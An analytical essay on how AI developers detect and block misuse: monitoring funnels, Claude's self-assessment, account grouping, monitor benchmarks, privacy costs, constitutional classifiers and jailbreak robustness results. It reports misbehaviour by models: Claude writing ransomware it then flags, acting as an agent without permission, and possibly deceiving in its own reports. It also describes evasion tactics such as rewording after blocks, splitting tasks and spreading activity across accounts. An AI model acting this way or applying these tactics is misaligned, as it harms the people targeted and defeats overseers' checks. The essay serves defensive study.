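| What reviewers read | Harmful conversations found per day | Harmless conversations read per day |
|---|---|---|
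| Random conversations | 0.01 | 1,000 |
| Random flags from the first check | 0.9 | 999 |
| Everything that passes both checks | 85 | 100 |

The 0.1% is the figure to doubt. The harmless conversations that reach the second check are the ones the first check has already mistaken for harmful, such as a novelist's poisoning scene or a nurse's question about overdoses. They are probably harder to clear than ordinary conversations, and the result is sensitive to how much harder they are:

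| False-positive rate of the second check | False flags per day | Harmful conversations found with 1,000 reviews |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 100 | 85 |
| 1% | 1,000 | 78 |
| 5% | 5,000 | 17 |
| 10% | 10,000 | 8 |

This arrangement saves a lot of computing. Suppose the first check adds 2% to the computing needed to run the model, and the second would add 25% if it read every conversation. Because the second check reads only one conversation in a hundred, it adds 0.25%, for a total of 2.25%.

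However, the six harmful conversations that the first check misses never reach the second check or a reviewer. If the reviewers spent their 800 spare reviews on random conversations, they would find one of the 15 harmful conversations that the two checks miss only about once every two years. Random sampling is useful for estimating how common ordinary failures are, but it almost never finds something this rare.

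An overall detection rate can also hide poor detection in one category. If 90 of 100 harmful conversations involve fraud and 10 involve biological weapons, a check that catches 88 of the fraud conversations and only 6 of the biological weapons conversations still detects 94% overall. A check can therefore use the same computing effort on every conversation and still protect much less well against some categories than others.

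The developer can correct this by making the first check more sensitive in one category. Suppose 100,000 conversations a day concern biology, and the developer lets the check wrongly flag 5% of them instead of 1%. The second check then has to process another 4,000 conversations, and the reviewers get about four more false flags a day. If the change raises detection from six biological cases to nine, it is well worth the extra work. A developer can therefore run the first check on every conversation and still concentrate on high-risk categories, sometimes with very little extra work.

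Developers already use this kind of funnel. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes the search of 481 million internal transcripts mentioned earlier, in which a first scan passed 1.9% to Claude. Anthropic's *next generation constitutional classifiers* explains that the company has also used two stages to block answers.

A first-stage check on all traffic covers only the traffic that someone has connected it to. Anthropic discovered that its biological weapons filters had been off on the platforms where contractors chat with its models and rate the answers. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the gap was still open when Anthropic published its first Risk Report in February 2026, and the company has since raised its assessment of the risk its models posed that month from very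 low to low. Anthropic had not considered these platforms at all in the February report. It thinks the gap is very unlikely to have raised real-world risk, but said it pointed to "an increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us".

### Claude's assessment of its own conversations

The first check has to be cheap, but a weak one misses most of the misuse at the start. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's attempt to avoid this trade-off. After each of Claude's answers, the system adds a short instruction asking Claude to reflect on the safety of the conversation. Claude replies with a short report stating whether the request may be harmful, what kind of harm it involves, how urgently a person should look at it, and whether Claude refused, along with a one-sentence explanation. The user doesn't see this exchange,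 and it doesn't carry over into the rest of the conversation.

The method needs little extra computing because Claude has already processed the conversation. While a model writes an answer, it stores its intermediate calculations on all the text so far in what engineers call the KV cache. Claude can reuse them, so the assessment adds only a short instruction and a few words of output. 凤凰网's *难怪Claude突然封号！Anthropic自曝* (2026), a Chinese news report on the method, puts the output at about 10 tokens (word fragments) and the added computing at less than 2%. A separate monitoring model has to process the whole conversation from the start. In earlier research, Anthropic found that using its small Claude 3.5 Haiku model to filter the larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet raised running costs by about 25%.

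On Claude Fable 5, self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labeled potentially harmful and 94% of those it labeled high priority, with a false-positive rate of 1%.

These rates measure agreement with another classifier, so the true detection rate could be higher or lower. If the stronger classifier finds only 80% of the high-priority misuse, self-assessment would catch 94% of that 80%, or about 75% of the total, plus any misuse it caught that the classifier missed. Those extra catches would count as false positives in Anthropic's test, even though they would be the most valuable flags.

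Larger models are much better at this. 凤凰网 reports a separate comparison of four sizes in which the smallest caught about 16% of violations at the same 1% false-positive rate, the next two caught 44% and 53%, and the largest caught 96%. In the example with 10 million conversations, a first check that caught 16% would leave reviewers with 14 harmful conversations a day instead of 85, however good the second check was. *The bitter lesson of misuse detection* reports a similar result: commercial monitoring products performed poorly in tests, and a leading general-purpose model did significantly better when the testers simply asked it to watch the inputs.

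In self-assessment, the model that held the conversation also assesses it, so monitoring is weakest for people who use a developer's smallest model. This may be tolerable for biological weapons, where a small model has less to offer, but it is more worrying for spam or simple fraud, where a small model is capable enough to help.

### Harm types left out of training

Self-assessment would be an especially good first check if it also caught misuse that nobody had prepared it for. *Building Safeguards for Claude* describes how Anthropic has long run several classifiers at once, each looking for a particular kind of harm. These classifiers cover a kind of harm only after somebody has thought of it and built a classifier for it.

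Anthropic trained Claude in two steps to write the assessments. First, a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, used the company's safety rules to write example reports for Claude to imitate. The examples paired real violations, such as scanning a hospital's network, with innocent requests that resemble them, such as studying software flaws for an exam. Claude then practised in simulated conversations and earned rewards for getting the format, the kind of harm, the refusal and the priority right.

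Researchers tested how far this training carries over by removing all examples of cyberattacks or financial fraud from the training data. 凤凰网's *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！Anthropic自曝新动作，Claude已开始全天候暗中监视用户* (2026), a second report on the same site, says that detection hardly fell in the missing categories and stayed at 80% to over 90% for fraud.

This is good evidence that a developer does not need separate training examples for every category, which weakens one reason for concentrating. But fraud was missing only from the training examples for writing assessments, and Claude had already learned from many books and news stories that fraud is wrong. A kind of misuse that no one has yet described would be a harder test, but researchers can't easily build one. About a third of the flags from live use fell outside Anthropic's existing rules, according to 凤凰网. Some of these may be new kinds of misuse and others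 mistakes, so the figure doesn't show how well Claude detects misuse that no one has described.

### Misuse that other methods missed

Anthropic ran self-assessment from June 2026 and announced it in October. Zhang and colleagues at Anthropic say it revealed large-scale misuse that no other method had found. 凤凰网 reports that a single business customer accounted for more than 100,000 serious violations involving child abuse, and that Anthropic passed the evidence to the US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children. In September, the method led Anthropic to a group that was using its coding tool to automate scams in which the swindler first wins the victim's trust. It also flagged cases where Claude, working as an agent, had done something it had no permission to do and no user was at fault.

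More than half of the offending organisations had set off no other alarm in the previous month, which is a strong reason to run a general check alongside the specialised ones. This figure doesn't measure how much misuse both kinds of check missed, because Anthropic can count only what it found.

Self-assessment was much less useful for stopping attacks in progress. In a test with 24 harmful tasks, attackers succeeded 79% of the time without it and 54% when the system blocked whatever Claude flagged. An attacker who gets blocked learns which sentence triggered the block and can reword it. When Claude recorded its assessment silently, it flagged 21 of the 24 attempts. Anthropic therefore collects the flags and reviews them every night.

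Silent monitoring acts only after a delay. Closing a scammer's account overnight forces the scammer to start again, but it comes too late to stop someone who wanted a single dangerous recipe. Silent monitoring suits misuse that takes many sessions, while irreversible harm needs a safeguard that acts before the user receives the answer.

### The model as its own judge

O'Shei (2026), in *Claude self-assessment trades independence for context*, objects that the judge is the same model the attacker has just persuaded to help. If the attacker has convinced Claude that an attack is an authorised exercise, Claude may repeat that claim in its assessment. A small separate classifier understands less, but it is isolated from the argument that worked on Claude.

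A model can recognise misuse that it failed to refuse, which makes it useful for monitoring. *The bitter lesson of misuse detection* warns that a model will often answer a question it has itself flagged as harmful. In an example from Anthropic, a user claims to be running a security exercise and asks for a program that encrypts files, then asks for it to delete the originals, leave a ransom note and spread to other computers. Claude writes the program, then rates the conversation 10 out of 10 for priority and records that it did not refuse. The 21 flags in 24 attempts also suggest that many successful attackers get the model to comply without preventing it from recognising the misuse afterwards.

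But as far as anyone has reported, those attackers were not trying to influence a hidden assessment. Now that Anthropic has published the method, an attacker can try to write text that steers both the assessment and the answer.

The objection is harder to answer when the model itself is at fault. Anthropic's researchers acknowledge that Claude tends to be lenient about its own actions. Because the same weights produce a model's answers and its reports, a model that deceived people in its answers could also deceive them in its reports. The first stage will probably also miss any harm that Claude Mythos Preview fails to recognise, because that model was used to teach self-assessment.

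O'Shei expects companies to combine self-assessment with fixed limits that a model can't get around by arguing, and notes that customers have no independent check on the provider's verdicts. In a pilot that began in February 2026, Anthropic let outside research groups, including METR, ask a fixed set of questions about a sample of conversations. But Claude reads the conversations and answers the questions, so even these researchers rely on Claude's account of the traffic.

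### Grouping by topic and by account

Some misuse can't be detected from a single conversation. A data thief might ask on different days how to list the computers on a network, how to test passwords, and how to compress a large set of files, but many system administrators ask all three questions too. To detect the pattern, a monitor has to group conversations before judging them, and how it groups them determines which patterns it can find.

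Anthropic's early monitoring tool, Clio, grouped conversations by topic. Axios' *Anthropic's new weapon to detect abuse* (2024) explains that Clio extracted facts from each conversation, such as its subject and number of turns, then clustered similar ones. Staff could look through the clusters for anything odd. They used Clio to watch questions about the 2024 elections, and it exposed a network of spammers, according to onut's *Clio* (2024).

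Grouping conversations by topic works well when many accounts do the same thing. If 300 fake accounts hold two conversations each, no account looks busy, but 600 nearly identical requests stand out. Clio left out rare topics to protect the privacy of the people who raised them, so it was a poor tool for finding a lone attacker with an unusual aim, the person a developer worried about biological weapons most wants to find.

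*Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* (Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues) describes another approach, taken after Anthropic let Claude operate computers in October 2024. A model summarises each interaction and then summarises the summaries, so a reviewer can start with the overall pattern and work down to the details. Sumers and colleagues called it early research.

Grouping by account works better for catching the thief, because the three requests have nothing in common except their sender. It also makes a mediocre check much more accurate. In another invented example, 500,000 users hold 20 conversations each. The check catches half of harmful conversations and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. One user is an attacker whose 20 conversations are all harmful.

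| Flags needed before a person looks at the account | Chance of catching the attacker | Innocent accounts sent for review |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Almost 100% | About 91,000 |
| 2 | Almost 100% | About 8,400 |
| 4 | 99.9% | About 21 |

Requiring four flags nearly eliminates the false alarms and barely reduces detection. Anthropic's nightly review therefore groups the flags by organisation and sends the accounts with several serious flags to its enforcement staff.

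The result assumes that false flags fall on users at random, but they don't. A toxicologist may set off the check in every conversation. If all the false flags came from 1% of users, all with jobs like that, requiring four flags before a review would still send 5,000 innocent accounts to reviewers. Permission lists can help. A customer's administrator can tell Claude which software its staff are allowed to attack, and Claude then doesn't flag that work but still flags attacks on anything else.

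An attacker can also spread 20 conversations evenly over ten accounts so that none of them collects four flags, so the developer needs to link accounts through payments, devices or employers. Counting flags should never be the only rule, because even one conversation about releasing a virus deserves immediate review.

### Enterprise Frontier Safeguards

Until recently, this kind of monitoring did not cover an important group of customers: businesses with agreements under which Anthropic keeps none of their data. 凤凰网 describes such an agreement as the only way to avoid self-assessment. The older safeguards for these customers checked each request separately, so they could miss an attack spread over many requests or sessions. In September 2026, Anthropic reported an operation against roughly 50 organisations in which one AI agent handed tasks to others and kept stolen passwords from session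 to session.

Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which entered public testing in November 2026, is meant to close the gap. Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse*, describes its purpose as spotting misuse spread over many requests while the data stays in the customer's own cloud. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data*, sets out how it works:

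1. The customer stores its conversations in its own cloud account and encrypts them with its own keys.
2. Automated systems read the stored conversations and look for patterns across requests.
3. If they find one, they write a "Safety Case", which contains none of the prompts or answers.
4. The customer's security team collects the case and investigates.

Staff at Anthropic and the cloud companies cannot read the conversations, and Anthropic does not train models on them. The customer pays for the storage.

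This should work well for a company worried about a dishonest employee, a stolen password or an agent that exceeds its instructions. It should work less well when the company itself is the attacker, because a front company set up to run scams would be investigating itself. The system can deter that kind of misuse only if the provider also learns enough to close the account.

### Scoring monitors against a budget of false alarms

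Developers can compare monitors only if they agree on what counts as a success and what counts as a cost. In *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026) built about 6,200 transcripts of AI agents at work and ran 17 versions of monitors on them. In some transcripts, the user breaks a harmful goal into innocent-looking steps. In others, the user is honest, but an email or web page that the agent reads contains an attacker's instructions (prompt injection).

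On the benchmark, each monitor may flag at most 10% of harmless transcripts, and its score is the share of harmful transcripts it catches within that limit. A fixed limit is sensible for comparing monitors, because any monitor can catch everything by flagging everything. But 10% is generous for live use. On a service with 10 million conversations a day, it means a million false flags a day, ten times as many as at the 1% rate in Anthropic's test. A score of 94% on the benchmark is therefore a much weaker result than the same score for self-assessment would be. The main score leaves out computing costs, which differ because some monitors reread the whole history at every message.

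| What the monitor judges | Split-up tasks caught | Prompt injections caught | First flag at the right time, split-up tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's latest message alone | 78% | 82% | 33% |
| The purpose of everything so far | 96% | Could not meet the 10% limit | 17% |
| The agent's latest action, given everything so far | 94% | 99.7% | 43% |

Letting the monitor read the history raised detection of split-up tasks from 78% to 96%, which supports looking across requests. But the monitor that judged the overall purpose was useless against prompt injection. The attacker's text appeared in the transcript whether the agent obeyed or ignored it, so a monitor that reacted to alarming words could not distinguish the two cases. Even at its strictest setting, it flagged 63% of the harmless transcripts. Having the monitor judge whether the agent was doing something harmful fixed this and barely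 reduced performance on split-up tasks. A developer that tuned its monitor on only one kind of misuse would have missed this problem.

The last column measures the timing of a monitor's first flag. In one transcript, the agent commits to sending a fake login email at message 25 and mails the stolen passwords to the attacker at message 68. Pramod and colleagues count a first flag between those messages as a success. A flag at message 1 would stop the agent before it had done anything wrong, and one at message 71 would come too late. No monitor succeeded on more than half of the split-up tasks, nearly always because it flagged too early.

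Timing matters a great deal for a monitor that interrupts work, but less for a nightly review, where a person will read the whole transcript anyway. A developer should therefore choose the score that fits how the monitor will be used.

Pramod and colleagues used one model, Gemma 4, to write the transcripts and another to mark where the harm began. They caution that a good score does not show that the monitor would catch an attacker who is trying to evade it. The UK AI Security Institute has found that the miss rate evaluators measure depends heavily on which test cases they choose.

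### What checking everyone costs in privacy

A check that adds only 2% to computing costs still reads every conversation. When Anthropic announced self-assessment, many users were angry to learn that Claude had been writing reports about them for four months. Some of them had treated Claude as a colleague or confidant. Pramod and colleagues call a monitor "a surveillance mechanism over user interactions" and treat its false alarms as an ethical issue. Most of their monitors flagged between 28% and 48% of the transcripts in which the agent immediately refused the harmful request, so a user may come under suspicion even though nothing happened.

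Falling costs make the objection stronger. When a good monitor added a quarter to the cost of every answer, no company would run one on everything without a serious reason, so the expense protected people's privacy. Now that a monitor adds only 2%, that protection is gone. With a 1% false-positive rate per conversation, an innocent person who holds 20 conversations has about an 18% chance of being flagged at least once.

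A flag can lead to a police report. Brinsa (2026), in *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can*, describes two cases from 2026 in which Anthropic went to the police. In one, a man told Claude he meant to kill the company's chief executive. He said afterwards that he was joking, and police had not charged him by early September. In the other, a woman in Florida wrote that she would shoot up a sheriff's office. Automated monitoring flagged her messages, human reviewers read them, and deputies arrested her. She told investigators that she used Claude as a diary. Brinsa objects that nobody outside the company knows who makes these decisions or what the threshold is, but doesn't think Anthropic should have kept quiet in either case.

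Defenders of universal checks can answer that people read far fewer private conversations this way. In the example with 10 million conversations, random review would expose 1,000 harmless conversations a day to reviewers and find almost no misuse. Two automatic checks would expose 100 and find 85 harmful ones. Watching only certain topics or users would require fewer automatic checks, but it would put biologists and security researchers under permanent suspicion for doing their jobs.

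This argument is persuasive about human reading, which is the part most people mind, but less so about records. The first check in the example produces more than 36 million false flags a year, each recording that an innocent person said something suspicious. A court could demand those records, a thief could steal them, and later managers could use them for purposes not yet mentioned. Enterprise Frontier Safeguards shows that a provider can monitor conversations without letting its staff read or keep them, but so far only organisations get that arrangement. Publishing the thresholds for police referrals, and how often reviewers find that a flag was wrong, would answer much of Brinsa's complaint without greatly weakening detection.

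A developer could also delete every flag that the second check clears, which would leave about 185 records a day instead of 100,000. But it needs those weak flags, kept for weeks and grouped by account, to catch an attacker who never says anything alarming in one conversation. This means keeping flags on many innocent people, so the developer should probably do it only for the categories where a missed attacker could do the most damage.

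## Blocking by category and whether protection carries over

Overnight monitoring comes too late to stop someone who needs only one dangerous answer, so developers also block some answers before the user reads them. The strongest blocking safeguards cover only a few categories, chiefly biological and chemical weapons and, more recently, cyberattack. GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, a 2026 survey of current practice, focuses on much the same categories. A developer gives up little by concentrating on them if the protection carries over to other categories, such as fraud, but may leave those others almost undefended if it doesn't.

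### What it takes to block one category

Anthropic's blocking system, Constitutional Classifiers, is based on a "constitution", a list of plain-language rules about what to block and what to allow. For chemical weapons, *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) lists purifying a restricted chemical as harmful and explaining high-school chemistry as harmless. A model without safety training writes questions and answers to fit each rule, and other steps translate and reword them and add known kinds of jailbreak. The classifier learns from these examples and from a large pool of harmless conversations.

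A developer has to repeat much of this work for every new category. A chemist can tell school chemistry from weapons chemistry, but isn't much help in telling a romance scam from a love letter.

Wrongful refusals also add up. If a developer runs a separate classifier for each of n categories, and each independently refuses a share r of harmless requests, the share of harmless requests that at least one classifier refuses is 1 − (1 − r)ⁿ. The table uses two values of r that Anthropic measured, 0.38% in 2025 and 0.05% in the 2026 version.

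| Categories with their own classifier | Refused if each refuses 0.38% | Refused if each refuses 0.05% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.38% | 0.05% |
| 5 | 1.9% | 0.25% |
| 20 | 7.3% | 1.0% |
| 314 | 70% | 15% |

The last row uses the number of detailed categories in AIR-Bench 2024, the safety test built from laws and company policies. The true totals would be lower, because some refusals on ordinary traffic are correct and one question can set off several classifiers. A toxicologist might trip the filters for chemistry, biology and illegal drugs at once. That overlap reduces the number of refusals but concentrates them on the same people.

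Even a very accurate classifier can cost more than the harm it prevents in a minor category. Suppose a wrongful refusal costs the user 50 cents of lost time. On a service with 2.5 billion messages a day, roughly ChatGPT's volume, wrongly refusing 0.05% of them costs users 625,000 dollars a day, or about 228 million a year. That is worth paying to prevent a pandemic with an expected harm of 1 billion dollars a year, but not to prevent 100 million dollars of fraud a year. If the pandemic is ten times less likely than the developer thinks, its expected harm is also only 100 million dollars a year, and the classifier isn't worth its cost there either.

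A developer can make mistaken blocks less disruptive. Requests blocked on Claude Fable 5 go to a less capable model, so users usually still get an answer. This made it easier for Anthropic to launch with almost all biology requests blocked, rather than hold the whole model back for weeks or months while researchers refined the classifier.

The later update, which cut these fallbacks by about 85%, took several weeks. Staff rewrote the constitution to describe harmless uses in detail, consulted experts inside and outside the company, and retrained the classifier. Expert work can therefore reduce some of users' frustration, but only in the category the experts know.

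The remaining refusals are harder to remove. Harmful and harmless projects can need the same answer, so a better classifier can't always separate them. For example, scientists have to grow a pathogen to make a live vaccine against it, and they developed the blood-pressure drug captopril by isolating toxic components of snake venom. Anthropic also blocks some requests that are very likely harmless, as a safety margin. It offers several other models with looser biology safeguards to professional researchers after checking who they are.

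### Anthropic's classifiers from 2025 to 2026

The 2025 system used one classifier to read the user's input and another to read the answer as the model wrote it, so it could cut off a harmful answer partway through. For the main test, Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. The attackers had to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons. They spent more than 3,000 hours trying, and nobody got answers to all ten with even half the detail an unprotected model would give.

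The prototype refused far too many harmless requests to be suitable for ordinary use. A later version, built to block help with chemical weapons, was more practical. In automated tests, the model refused over 95% of jailbreak attempts with the classifiers, compared with 14% without them. The classifiers raised refusals on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points and the cost of running the model by 23.7%.

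A public challenge then showed that universal jailbreaks were possible but difficult. According to Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), 339 people got past the classifiers on the first of eight questions about chemical weapons, but only four got through all eight. Those four took an average of 50 hours, and none took less than 33. The company warned that the classifiers it deployed were smaller and tuned to refuse less, so they might be easier to get past.

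*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic reduced the computation the system needs. The old classifiers each judged only one side of a conversation, and attackers had learned to exploit this, so the new one reads the answer together with the question. That increased computation by half. Anthropic then put a small classifier in front, which passed only about 10% of traffic to the larger one.

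The final version replaces the small classifier with a linear probe, a simple formula applied to numbers the model already computes while writing its answer. The probe therefore needs almost no extra compute. It sends about 5.5% of traffic to a separate classifier, and the system combines the two scores.

In the table, a high-risk jailbreak is an attack that got answers to at least six of eight CBRN questions, each with at least half the detail an unprotected model gives.

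| System | Computing cost (2025 design = 100) | High-risk jailbreaks found | Per million attempts | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| One classifier reading both sides | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then large one | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

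The clearest result is that the new design uses much less computing power than the older one. If the older design still added 23.7% to the computing power needed to run a model, the new one would add about 0.8%. With an increase that small, computing power is no longer a serious reason to limit blocking to one or two categories, though wrongful refusals and the demand on experts' time still are.

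The gain in robustness is less certain, because the last row is based on a single jailbreak. If the final system were no better than the one above it, testers would have found 1.7 jailbreaks on average in 198,000 attempts, and one or none almost half the time. The researchers also changed the questions and rewards between some rounds. Attackers spent 1,736 hours on the final system without finding a way to get all eight questions answered in half the detail. But specialists working outside the reward programme had found universal jailbreaks for the previous version, using automated tools and considerable effort.

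A successful jailbreak can also make the model less useful. When Cunningham and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4 a hard science test, its accuracy fell from 74% to 32% with one jailbreak and to 49% with another. An attacker who can't check the chemistry may not know which answers are wrong.

The system concentrates on certain attackers even within its own category. In the 2025 safeguards report, Anthropic assumed that a novice would need dozens of answers over weeks or months, so it worried most about universal jailbreaks. It acknowledged that protection was weaker against people who need only a little help or who take a route to a weapon that it had not focused on, but judged both cases less likely. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the company's August 2026 risk assessment, thezvi (2026) disputes this, arguing that an attacker may be stuck on only one or two steps, so a single answer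 could make a large difference. The objection is stronger for skilled groups than for novices, who are likely to get stuck again at the next step.

### OpenAI's layers and the move to cyberattack

According to OpenAI's *GPT-5* system card, the company turned on its biological safeguards in 2025 as a precaution, without definite evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm.

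OpenAI's blocking also has two stages. A fast classifier first decides whether a conversation concerns biology, and if it does, a slower model checks whether the answer breaks the rules. Cunningham and colleagues point out that their own first stage looks for jailbreak attempts instead. Screening by topic sends a student's homework on cell division to the slower check along with everything else in biology, but a developer can extend it by adding another topic and set of rules.

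OpenAI did this for cyberattacks. In February 2026 it released the first model it treated as highly capable in cybersecurity. Its *GPT-5.5* system card lists a separate set of cyber safeguards, with their own threat model, safety training, conversation monitor, account enforcement and rules for trusted users. According to NeuralTrust, a security company, the topic classifier in the GPT-5.6 version looks for both biology and cybersecurity. Another classifier monitors the model's internal activity and can pause an answer while a further check determines whether to block it. OpenAI used more than 700,000 GPU hours on automated searches for universal jailbreaks.

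For Astra, OpenAI put more effort into training the model itself to refuse. It reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in the company's own cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. These tests cover only the model layer, so they don't show how often an attacker would get past all the layers together.

Cyberattack requests are harder to block than weapons requests because a company's security staff look for the same flaws as an attacker and often ask the same questions. OpenAI therefore varies the rules by person. Astra refuses more requests from accounts OpenAI considers risky, and in the *GPT-5.6* system card, OpenAI invites security professionals to apply for models with fewer safeguards. Anthropic also lets some outside organisations test unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards. According to *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, Anthropic asked all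 of these organisations to commit to a set of safety practices after the break-ins during its own hacking exercises.

These exemptions spare defenders many refusals, but each one gives an attacker another account worth stealing. Staff also have to check applicants, so a developer can't easily offer exemptions in twenty categories at once.

### Whether one category's protection helps the others

The most direct evidence against carry-over comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that attacks companies' models with their cooperation. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) reports that a universal jailbreak for biological misuse took the institute's team about five hours, while one for other harmful categories in the same model took about ten minutes. Whatever safeguards the developer had added for biology gave those other categories very little protection.

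AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* offers two explanations for why protection differs between categories. Some safeguards, such as an additional monitoring model, cover only one category. Categories with fewer harmless uses may also be easier to defend without annoying users. AISI found uneven protection within categories too, with models directly answering some harmful requests without any jailbreak.

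The same report shows how much focused work can achieve. Breaking the biological safeguards of one leading system took an expert ten minutes. Breaking those of another, released six months later, took more than seven hours. Part of that difference was luck, because the first system was broken by an attack that was already public, whereas the second required a new one. Davies calls time a rough measure, and AISI has found a universal jailbreak for every system it has tested.

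So far, there is only weak evidence that protection spreads to every category as models become better at understanding what people want. In a competition that AISI ran with Gray Swan, models' scores on a hard science test explained only about 10% of the variation in how well they resisted attack. AISI concludes that a developer's effort matters much more.

Results for cyberattacks support this. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that AISI took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for malicious cyber requests to GPT-5.5, about as long as the better biological safeguards had held. By then OpenAI had built separate cyber safeguards. The models and tests differed, so the times aren't strictly comparable, but they fit the idea that a category becomes hard to attack after developers work on protecting it.

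Gray Swan's results for late 2026 look more favourable to carry-over. Its benchmarks measure how often a single jailbreak attempt gets a model to help with chemical or biological weapons.

| Model | Chemical weapons | Biological weapons |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% |

The models rank in the same order in both columns. But Gray Swan compares two neighbouring categories that OpenAI protects under one heading, so we can infer little from the similarity about fraud or surveillance. Even at a 2.9% success rate, someone who tried 24 times would have an even chance of succeeding at least once, if attempts were independent and the developer didn't close the account first.

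The nonprofit FAR.AI compared categories that are further apart. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) estimates how much an attacker using FAR.AI's automated tools would have to spend to find a jailbreak that works on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a domain. The testers found no such jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol in chemical, biological or cyber misuse, and they put the cost above $14,000. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the cost was under $300. For Grok 4.5, it was $58 for a jailbreak that worked in every domain tested and $24 for cyber misuse alone.

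Strong models were therefore strong in all three domains, but Anthropic and OpenAI had built safeguards for all three, so the test can't show whether protection carried over between domains or each company invested in each domain separately. To distinguish the two, the test would need to include a category that both companies had neglected. Grok's results point to a different kind of carry-over, in which one attack works in every domain because nothing in any of them stops it.

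### Detectors that recognise harm in general

Protection could carry over more easily if the classifier detected harm in general instead of the signs of one category. *The bitter lesson of misuse detection* tested this idea in early 2025 with a benchmark called BELLS. The benchmark had 990 plain prompts, divided equally between harmless, borderline and harmful, and more than 5,000 versions that used jailbreaks. The plain prompts covered 11 categories, from harassment and fraud to CBRN weapons. The test compared commercial detectors with general models that were simply asked whether each prompt was harmful.

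Two of the specialised products, LLM Guard and Prompt Guard, caught none of the plainly worded harmful requests in some categories, such as CBRN weapons and hacking. Some products had apparently learned to recognise the style of a jailbreak instead of its content. They would flag a request for a hot chocolate recipe if it was worded like a familiar jailbreak, but miss a direct question about bombs. No product caught more than 80% of harmful prompts in every category.

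General models did much better across the range. In a small trial of 100 prompts, a vote among three general models caught 94% of the harmful prompts, compared with 90% for the best single model. This fits with Claude's success at flagging kinds of harm that were left out of its self-assessment training.

The comparison is a little unfair to the products, because several were designed mainly to detect jailbreaks, not plain questions about weapons. The testers tried only a handful of products and had no access to Constitutional Classifiers, which are specialised by subject but built from general language models. All the results are also nearly two years old. BELLS is therefore evidence against shallow detectors, but it provides little evidence about whether a developer should train a capable detector for a single category.

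A model can also recognise harm across categories without refusing it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's answers contradicted its own judgement of the prompt about 30% of the time, and Mistral Large's did so more than half the time. To get broad protection from this recognition, a developer would have to block every prompt the model flags as harmful and accept that some harmless prompts would be refused too.

The tools for building a classifier seem to carry over to new categories, even where the protection doesn't. Anthropic can write a new constitution and reuse the programs that generate examples, the probe and the reward scheme for testers. Suppose the first classifier takes 20 weeks, of which 12 go into shared tools and 8 into the category itself. A team that reused its tools could protect three categories in 36 weeks, while a team that started from nothing each time would need 40 weeks to protect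 two. Because most of the shared work is done for the first category, a developer that has already built strong biological safeguards has a better case for covering more categories than one that is just starting.

In Anthropic's 2025 challenge, people who had already got past the safeguards on seven of the eight questions still needed at least three more hours for the last. If an attack doesn't transfer easily even between two questions about chemical weapons, a defender shouldn't expect a chemistry classifier to transfer easily to fraud.

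### The contractor channel

A good classifier for the right category can still leave people unprotected if the developer doesn't connect it everywhere the model is used. For example, Anthropic's biological weapons filters were off on contractor platforms from May 2025, when the company first released models with those filters, until April 2026. The Next Web reports that about 50,000 people had access and produced roughly 133 million exchanges.

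The cause was a setting meant only for internal use. It turned off both blocking and logging, so flagged conversations never reached a reviewer. Most of the contractors could hold open-ended conversations with the models. Outside vendors had vetted the contractors, but many of those vendors could not have screened out even the less sophisticated attackers that Anthropic worries about. Anthropic conceded that an attacker could probably have got a job with one of the vendors.

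After discovering the gap, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 read every message that people had sent during those months. It marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of them, and all but 62 of the other 440 came from deliberate red-teaming. This result is fairly reassuring, because thousands of people seeking weapons would probably have produced more high-risk transcripts. It is weaker evidence against misuse by one careful person, because the review had to judge people by what they typed, and Anthropic warns that sophisticated attackers disguise dangerous work as ordinary research.

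ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of the document, criticises how Anthropic changed its February rating for known kinds of chemical and biological weapons from very low to low, calling it a "quiet retroactive downgrade". The change was public, but it was easy to miss in 186 pages, and most news coverage led with the company's rating for misaligned AI.

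thezvi accepts the low rating for now and praises Anthropic for disclosing so much, but objects to how long such mistakes last and how many conversations they affect. The commentary also argues that someone who claims to have beaten the classifiers may well have gone around them instead of through them. There is other evidence for this. The report also disclosed that a few contractors had obtained a key that gave them unrestricted conversations with Claude Mythos Preview. In the 2025 tests, one apparent universal jailbreak turned out to be a fault that let users receive a little more text after the classifier had flagged an answer. And AISI could not check OpenAI's repairs to GPT-5.5 because of a configuration problem in the version it received.

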